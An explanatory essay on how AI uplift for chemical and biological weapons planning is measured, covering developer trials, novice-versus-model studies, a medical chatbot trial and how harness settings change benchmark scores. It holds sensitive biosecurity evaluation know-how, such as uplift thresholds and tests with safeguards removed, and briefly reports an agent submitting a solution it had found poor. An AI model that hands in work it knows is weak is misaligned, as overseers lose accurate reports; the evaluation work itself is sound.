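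Researchers can design scores that give less credit to plans with fatal errors. The geometric mean in the RAND study lowered the scores of plans that were strong in one area and very weak in the other. OpenAI's graders gave no points for later steps in a category if the participant had missed a preliminary one, so the bread plan with the boiling water would keep only the three points it earned before the yeast. OpenAI also noted that, in principle, only a full 10 indicated success at a step. On four of the five tasks, too few people scored 9 or 10 to analyse how often they did, which would have been the closest measure to a success rate.

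### Developers test their own models

Published trials of this kind were still uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. It evidently didn't count OpenAI's GPT-4 study, perhaps because that study tested an older model.

Anthropic described the trial in its 2025 system card (a developer's report on testing a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports the ratios to the control group's score as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and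 2.53 for Opus 4. It says the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable, so the measured gap between the two models may be too large.

All participants made what Anthropic calls critical failures. If the term means what it suggests, no plan from any group would have worked as written. The higher scores are still informative. Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A plan with one fatal error is presumably closer to working than a plan with five, but the trial can't show how much closer.

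The ratio of 2.53 is also imprecise. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points around both the control and the Opus 4 averages. By a rough calculation, the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval is about 3.6 if that margin is a standard deviation, or about 4.4 if it is already a 95% interval. Both are well above 2.8, the highest ratio at which Anthropic had decided risk would remain acceptable. The company treated the result as inconclusive and released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

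The maximum possible ratio depends on the control group's score. The control group averaged 25%, so perfect scores from everyone with Claude would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. Anthropic had set the level for significant additional risk at a ratio of 5 or a difference of 80 points, so no model could have reached either level in this trial.

Anthropic presents these results as an update to the RAND study and attributes the change to better models, which are probably part of the explanation. But RAND's teams used chatbots with their safeguards on, worked for longer, and had a different task and scoring method, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of better models. Anthropic's comparison of its own models is more informative. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53, lower than either Claude 4 model.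 This comparison is also limited, because Anthropic had tested Sonnet 3.7 in a previous round and the groups were small.

Later trials recruited people who already knew a lot of biology. Secondary accounts of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 report that participants with PhD-level expertise scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two human trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

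Accounts of the Mythos Preview results are harder to reconcile. One gives average scores, out of 1, of 0.64 for PhD biologists with the model and 0.37 for those with the internet alone. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group in the virology trial. The model group's score is 1.7 times the first control figure and 2.4 times the second, so I would not put much weight on either ratio. The same summary reports an average of 4.3 critical failures among participants with Mythos Preview and 6.6 among those with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If those figures are right, even trained biologists with the stronger model averaged several serious errors each.

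These ratios are lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, but that doesn't mean the newer models help less. The tasks and participants were different, and an expert control group leaves less room for improvement. With a control score of 0.37, even perfect scores in the group using the model would give a ratio of only 2.7. Because of these differences, the expert trials also can't be used to estimate how much the newer models help novices.

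In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel ones. A developer can base such judgements on expert interviews with the model and automated tests as well as on human trials. Because they are conclusions about risk, a reader can't convert them into scores for people working with and without the model.

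### A larger trial of beginners

Gupta and colleagues conducted a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 participants who had limited training. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In each field, one group used only the internet, another used a pre-release model, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Most groups had 42 to 49 people. At least two technical experts and two security experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

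Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call material uplift. The model had to improve at least one measure by 10% of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. (The 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would have narrowly missed the 10% requirement.) Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then added safeguards and reports that the model no longer produced material uplift in follow-up tests.

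The absence of material uplift in the biological plans is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little for people revising old ones would not meet the standard for material uplift, even though a real attacker needs only one of these kinds of help. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

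The revision comparison also has no proper control. Everyone who came back on the second day had the model, so any improvement could have come from practice or a fresh look rather than from the model. The first-day comparison between people who planned with and without the model doesn't have this problem and is the better estimate of uplift.

The chemical trial illustrates the difference between a model's ability and the uplift it gives. In 69% of the cases they rated, experts judged the model's instructions to be at least as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But the technical quality of the participants' plans showed no material uplift. The control group may have found adequate information online, or the participants may not have used the model's instructions well.

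### Plans that nobody carries out

Gupta and colleagues also asked the experts to estimate the probability that a whole plan would succeed. This estimate is closer to a success rate than a sum of points is, because one fatal error can bring it close to zero. But it is still a guess, because nobody can check it by carrying out the plan, and attacks of this kind are so rare that experts have little experience to calibrate against.

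OpenAI used blinded scoring, as did Gupta and colleagues. Anthropic used outside participants and graders, which helps, but it doesn't say in its account of the Opus 4 trial whether Deloitte knew who had used Claude. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since a high score could require it to add costly safeguards.

Outsiders can't easily check the scoring. OpenAI withheld its tasks and full rubric, and Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results private, because the details could help an attacker. This is sensible, but it means readers usually can't tell whether the hardest step in a plan was worth half the points or one point in fifty. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners, who are better placed to judge.

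Written plans can make people look more capable than they are, because a correct sentence about a difficult procedure gets full marks even if the writer could never perform it. They can also make people look less capable than they are, because writers don't see the results of their mistakes. A baker who uses boiling water can see that the dough hasn't risen and ask the chatbot why, but someone who writes "boiling water" in a plan loses the point.

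## Why do novices with a model often score below the model alone?

Many questions about laboratory work have answers that specialists already agree on, whereas an expert grading an attack plan has to guess whether it would work. In a February 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues put the same questions of this kind to novices with only the internet, novices with models, and models alone. Novices with models scored far higher than those with only the internet, but on most of the tests the best model scored higher still on its own.

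### Fifty-seven novices and eight tests

The ten novices from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions from six tests over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the comparison is largely between the same people under both conditions. The other 47, who could program, took two tests that involved coding. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

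Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants submitted their best guess every half hour and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last guess.

Participants in the AI condition could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, once an hour. Participants in the control condition had internet access with AI summaries switched off.

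Zhang and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They argue that this gave the control group little reason to cheat. It also gave everyone less reason to persist with hard questions, which makes these novices a poor stand-in for a determined attacker.

### From 5% to 17%

Across all the tests, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after a statistical adjustment for variability. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study's abstract describes the novices with models as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of their odds of success, not of their success rates.

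Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the control figure. If the 5% is exact, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, or 2.4 and 5.3 times the control figure.

Novices with models beat the control condition on seven of the eight tests. The largest gain was on one of the coding tasks, where the average score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. Novices with models did no better on Long-Form Virology, a 13-hour task. They averaged 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of uplift to a scientific paper they gave both groups. The paper described the method the task was about, so participants had to interpret the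 paper rather than search the literature. This task support removed a step at which a model could have helped.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits a comment from a control participant, who found the task manageable without a model because it involved less searching and summarising than other tasks. But only 15 people took this task, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and had to drop three of the ten scoring criteria for the last part.

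### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has become a common measure of whether a model can give expert help in a laboratory. SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, had other experts review them without knowing who wrote them, and kept 322. It left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

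In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. There are 16 ways to mark four statements and 1,024 ways to mark ten, so random guessing would succeed between 0.1% and 6% of the time. The novices without models scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing.

That low score is partly a result of how SecureBio chose the questions. It removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search, and the control condition consists of non-experts with a web search. The filter is sensible because the test is designed to find problems for which people would normally need an experienced colleague. But a novice in a laboratory would also meet many problems that a search can solve, and a model would help less with those.

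SecureBio set a human benchmark by giving virologists questions in the areas they considered their strongest. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They averaged 22.1%. Images in the questions don't seem to explain this low score, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert average of 21.1% on the text-only questions. SecureBio thinks that the answer key records what several experts agreed on, and that individual experts are worse at matching this consensus than it had expected. On the whole test, o3 alone scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

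The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study attempted 60 of these questions and scored 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, by 41.3% to 31.0%. Overall, they did better than experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

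These comparisons favour the novices on time. Experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. Extra time evidently helped novices without a model very little, but it might have helped an expert more. The results are good evidence that a novice with a model can outscore a hurried expert on this kind of question, but weaker evidence that the novice can do an expert's job.

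The comparison with models working alone is less flattering to the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, whole test) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

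On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat every model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the study used only 18 questions from that test, and five correct answers would give the 27.8% score. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found the questions posted in full online.

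Part of the gap on the other tests comes from comparing people with the best model, because a novice choosing from a list doesn't know in advance which model that is. About a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored six points below o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. But a novice who submitted Gemini's answers unchanged could still have expected to score about ten points more than the novices did.

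### Between the model's answer and the user's

Zhang and colleagues looked for explanations in participants' notes. An AI annotator, blinded to who had used a model, labelled the notes for behaviour such as checking an answer or asking for an explanation. They also published a few randomly chosen notes from each condition. Both the labels and the published notes suggest several points at which a correct answer can fail to reach the answer sheet.

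A user first has to ask for the right thing. One participant found a model misleading because it looked for the best-fitting answers instead of listing every possible one. On a test that gives credit only for a complete set, an incomplete answer would get no credit, even if the model could have given the full set when asked. Another participant got generic suggestions until they asked for the exact detail the task required. When the models worked alone, the researchers always prompted them for all the correct statements.

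The model also needs the relevant context. One participant noticed that a model gave different answers when they included the answer choices and when they pasted only the question. This is easy to fix once noticed, but a person who asks only once won't see that the answer changes.

Recognising a wrong answer is harder, because the novice lacks the knowledge that would make it look wrong. In their notes, 83% of the participants with models mentioned checking what a model had told them. Yet participants with models scored only about 45% on answers they were completely certain of. Those without models scored about 35% on such answers, so access to models reduced overconfidence but left most of it.

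Having several models helps only if the user can choose between their answers. In one note on the Virology Capabilities Test, a participant described getting approval for a step from Claude and a warning against it from Gemini. The participant did outside research to resolve the conflict. Of the participants with models, 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. A novice who can't resolve such a conflict has to guess, and will sometimes discard the correct answer.

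Finally, the user has to act on good advice. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some participants overruled answers they should have kept. But this is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for the models. Participants also ran Deep Research on only 37.5% of the tasks for which they had it.

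Refusals are another possible explanation, since the models had their normal safeguards. They probably account for little of the gap. The notes of about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. (The abstract says that these people "reported little difficulty", which is stronger, because somebody who had trouble may simply not have written about it.)

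The labels in general should be treated with some caution. The percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had 57 people, so some participants were probably counted more than once. The annotator also recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of the control participants, who had no model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models increased by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, but only 17% of the participants with models ever received that label. Quotes from participants are more convincing than these estimates, but there are few of them.

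### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A much larger trial in medicine measured some of these losses directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and a separate group of doctors listed the relevant conditions.

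The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

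The control group did about as well as the people with models at choosing the action and significantly better at naming a condition, so uplift on the second measure was negative. The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models. If about a third of the people with models named one, that odds ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did, a rate 1.4 times as high.

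Bean and colleagues then searched the conversations to find where correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Averaged across the three models, this rate was about 26 percentage points below what the models scored alone. Participants' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower.

Missing information partly caused the first loss. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out details the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised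 one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of model inconsistency, though the missing detail may also have mattered.

The second loss came from participants choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

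The 60-point gap for naming conditions is probably somewhat too large, because a response counted as correct if any condition on it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists more conditions when it works alone will score higher even if it is no better at diagnosis. The gap for the course of action, where everyone had to pick one option, was about 12 to 14 points.

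Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated patients nor medical exam questions were a good guide to how well real people did with a model. When a second model played the patient in place of a person, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. It also did well on different scenarios from real people. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions about a condition correctly, while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

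### Would practised users do better?

In both studies, people got less from a model than it could produce alone, yet models gave large uplift in Zhang and colleagues' study and none in the medical trial. Much of this difference is probably due to what the control groups could look up. The medical scenarios involved common conditions covered on health service websites, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test excludes questions that a search can answer. The tasks also differed in length and pay. Zhang and colleagues' novices spent up to several hours on a question at $28 or $50 an hour, while participants in the medical trial received £2.25.

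The gap may mean that tests of models alone overstate what users get from them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 alone scored 43.8%, while novices who could use o3 and other models scored 27.7%. In the medical trial, anyone who expected users to match the models' own scores would have wrongly concluded that the models helped them.

The other reading is that the studies understate how well practised users would score. This is persuasive for Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, where the question is already written and includes all the details that matter. To match the model, a novice needs only to paste in the whole question, ask for every correct statement and submit the reply unchanged. That takes no knowledge of biology and very little skill with AI, and a motivated person could learn to do it in an afternoon. On tests like these, the model's own score is a better estimate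 of what a practised novice could achieve than the participants' average score.

Copying won't work when the important information is something only the user knows or can see on the laboratory bench. The person with the headache has to know that its sudden onset matters, or the model has to ask. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what looks wrong and describe it. SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed troubleshooting question already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner reach that point. That may be true for a patient beginner, but neither study tests it, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the questions and the medical scenarios took little time.

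For a novice doing practical work, the medical trial is therefore probably the better guide to how much of a model's ability gets lost, even though its subject is less closely related. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may handle incomplete prompts better. Bean and colleagues think newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but find it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would grow.

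A trial could separate the two readings by randomly assigning some novices to several days of practice with the models before the test. It could also tell half of the participants to submit the model's answer unless they found a specific error in it. If that instruction alone closed most of the gap, the main cause would be that novices reject model answers they should have kept. If it didn't, the more likely cause would be what novices ask the model and what they leave out of their prompts.

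The reason novices score below the model matters more as models improve. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test for an OpenAI model released to selected organisations in June 2026, higher than any human expert SecureBio had tested. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters off, so an ordinary user could meet refusals that its testers did not. But on questions a novice can copy and paste, the novice can get the benefit of each improvement in the model's score without becoming more skilled.

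## How much does the software around a model change its measured capability?

A novice who copies a model's answer does as well as the model, and the model's performance depends partly on the software around it. The same model can score very differently on the same tasks when an evaluator changes its instructions, its tools or what it keeps in memory. Most of the evidence comes from tests of AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps. These tests mainly cover programming, web browsing and puzzle games rather than laboratory biology.

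### What each part adds

The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the task begins. It can describe what a good answer looks like, but it can also lower the score. The instructions for AssistantBench, a test of web research, include a rule against guessing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models then withheld correct answers because they weren't sure the evidence was sufficient. A prompt can also inflate a score. The worked examples in the software supplied with a customer-service test included real test questions, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results.

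Tools let a model search the web, run code or edit files, but they also create new ways to fail. On three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but broken software probably lowered some of the scores.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software has to manage the model's memory. The software can drop the oldest text, which loses early observations, or replace it with a summary, called compaction, which may leave out a detail that matters later.

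The planning loop determines how the model chooses its next action. In the simplest common version, ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Other loops make it write a plan first or rate several possible actions. Planning can prevent aimless work, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

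Retries help only if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each of five independent attempts. There is a 67% chance that at least one attempt is right, but picking one of the five at random still gives only a 20% chance of success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeatedly, with and without telling them whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved scores on all five of their main benchmarks. Feedback made the most difference on a software repair test and on Humanity's Last Exam.

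The last part is the budget, usually a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares results on cybersecurity tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the length that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14 with the larger limit. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI explains the difference by suggesting that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

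### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that runs the test) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so it isn't simply the share of games won.

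The main difference was memory. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear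 how much each setting contributed.

Astra's two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from the maximum setting and the 99.9% is from two settings below it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
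| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than 80 at low effort, so its effect depends on the effort setting. Thinking harder each turn may partly make up for lost reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored close to the maximum at every setting, so extra effort could add little.

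The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. It is probably also closer to what customers get, since OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That makes Astra's score look about 13 times as high as Sol's. With both models on the Standard harness, it was eight times as high, which is still a very large improvement.

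### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to express such gains in a common unit, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different improvements. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain.

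Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and adding a tool raises its score from 40% to 60%. If a model without the tool would need an amount C′ to reach 60%, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the tool improved that score as much as five times the training compute would have.

One example is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute. On these tests, tool use therefore helped Toolformer as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. Teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% of its original training compute.

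Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. These techniques include scaffolding, but also further training that changes the model itself. They could estimate the gain for only one agent system, which was more than 10 on a programming test, but the system needed about 80 times as much computing to run.

These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in individual estimates. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training improves almost everything a model does, not just the tasks that a tool such as a calculator helps with.

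Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at cost instead, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the task gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They caution that the saving depends heavily on which general scaffold they used as the baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be tuned too closely to their tests.

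### Comparing scaffolds across models

Kapoor and colleagues built that leaderboard from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Task-specific scaffolds beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on software repair. The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

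*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points above the worst. This gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong. The ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so planning may explain only part of the difference.

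Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. But on the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports results that seem to support the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. However, high scores leave less room for differences, and the survey drew on results from several sources.

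Commercial scaffolds don't always beat simple ones. METR compared its own general scaffolds with two programming products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by measuring the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat the METR scaffold it was compared with in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. By contrast, *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's own software than with a general scaffold, though this test used only ten scenarios.

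METR's comparison may underrate how well Claude Code and Codex work for human users. People using these products often check the work during the task, but METR's test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no one could reply.

Some apparent scaffold effects may be due to chance. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but that the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If every attempt had an independent 82% chance of success, two runs with the same scaffold would also differ on about 11 or 12 tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so chance would probably explain fewer than that, but repeated runs are needed to measure how many. Chance may also explain part of the result in *ReCreate* (2026), in which one model solved 184 software problems across several scaffolds but only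 147 with the best one, because more attempts would solve more problems even if the scaffolds were identical.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far test results can support a ranking. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1. It was at least 0.935 for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Most of the tests used only two or three scaffolds, and adding tasks can't make up for that. With unlimited tasks, the highest possible reliability for a ranking of models on one benchmark is

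V / (V + W/k)

where V is the variation due to lasting differences between models, W is the variation due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight.

### When more effort doesn't help

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. In their abstract, they describe this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which counts ties as reductions. If effort made no difference, chance alone would lower about half of the scores, so the result shows that extra effort was unreliable rather than harmful. The higher setting also gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen and colleagues later allowed 16,000 per model call.

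*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, shows a similar pattern on programming tasks with three scaffolds. Higher effort settings always made the runs longer. Accuracy improved overall but levelled off or fell at some intermediate settings. The gains were smoother on eight benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

A larger total token budget doesn't always help either. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. AISI's much larger gains came from cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent can often test whether an approach works. A larger budget may help less with laboratory advice, because the model doesn't get the result of an experiment unless somebody reports it.

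### Does an evaluator's scaffold represent what a novice has?

Novices may not get the same gains from scaffolding as a skilled evaluator, who can write code, fix broken tools and spend weeks adjusting a scaffold to a model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on this for two of the models it tested. Most novices couldn't do the same. An evaluator's software may also signal to the model when it has found the right answer, which a novice often can't do.

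Novices can use scaffolds that others have built, including finished products such as Claude Code and Codex and specialised biology agents. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) describes Biomni, a biomedical research agent that can analyse data and design experiments. According to a Scripps AI Enablement listing, Biomni is open source, has a free web interface that requires no programming, and matched human experts on two parts of LAB-Bench, the biology research test. That score doesn't measure novice uplift. Biomni works semi-autonomously, with checkpoints at which a beginner may not be able to judge its work.

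A novice might also ask a strong model to write a scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 built scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model's average accuracy was 71.1% with scaffolds Opus built at low effort and 85.6% with those it built at its highest effort. This weakens the argument that only programmers can have a custom scaffold, though the user still has to specify the task and notice if the software is wrong.

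A good scaffold can be simple. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 contest scored highest with all its extra machinery switched off. Larger token budgets are also easy to use. In network-attack tests, AISI found that they improved performance without requiring particular technical skill from the operator, though the user does need enough money or access to obtain them.

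A simple scaffold may therefore approximate what a novice can get from a finished product fairly well, unless a specialised agent does much better on the task or the test supplies correctness feedback that the user wouldn't have. Evaluators can have novices use the product itself in tests, instead of guessing how closely their own software resembles it.

The product may improve after the test even if the model doesn't change. Developers can add tools, other people can build better scaffolds, and users can afford longer runs as computing gets cheaper. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections introduced before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. The right size for that buffer is hard to know when two memory settings can triple a score.

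### Safeguards are part of the test conditions

An evaluator also has to decide whether to test the public version of a model, which may refuse dangerous requests, or a research version with fewer safeguards. Suppose the research version answers 60% of a test's questions correctly. If the public version refuses 30% of the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 42%. The 60% score is the better estimate of the model's ability, while the 42% score shows how the released product performs on that test.

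In human trials, RAND's teams used chatbots with their safeguards on, while Anthropic removed the safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 trial. These trials differed in too many other ways to show how much the safeguards mattered. OpenAI's GPT-4 study gave a research version only to its experts, who also differed from the students in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the safeguards.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gained a great deal from public models even with safeguards on. Adding safeguards can still change the result for the same model, as Amazon reported when it retested its model on radiological planning.

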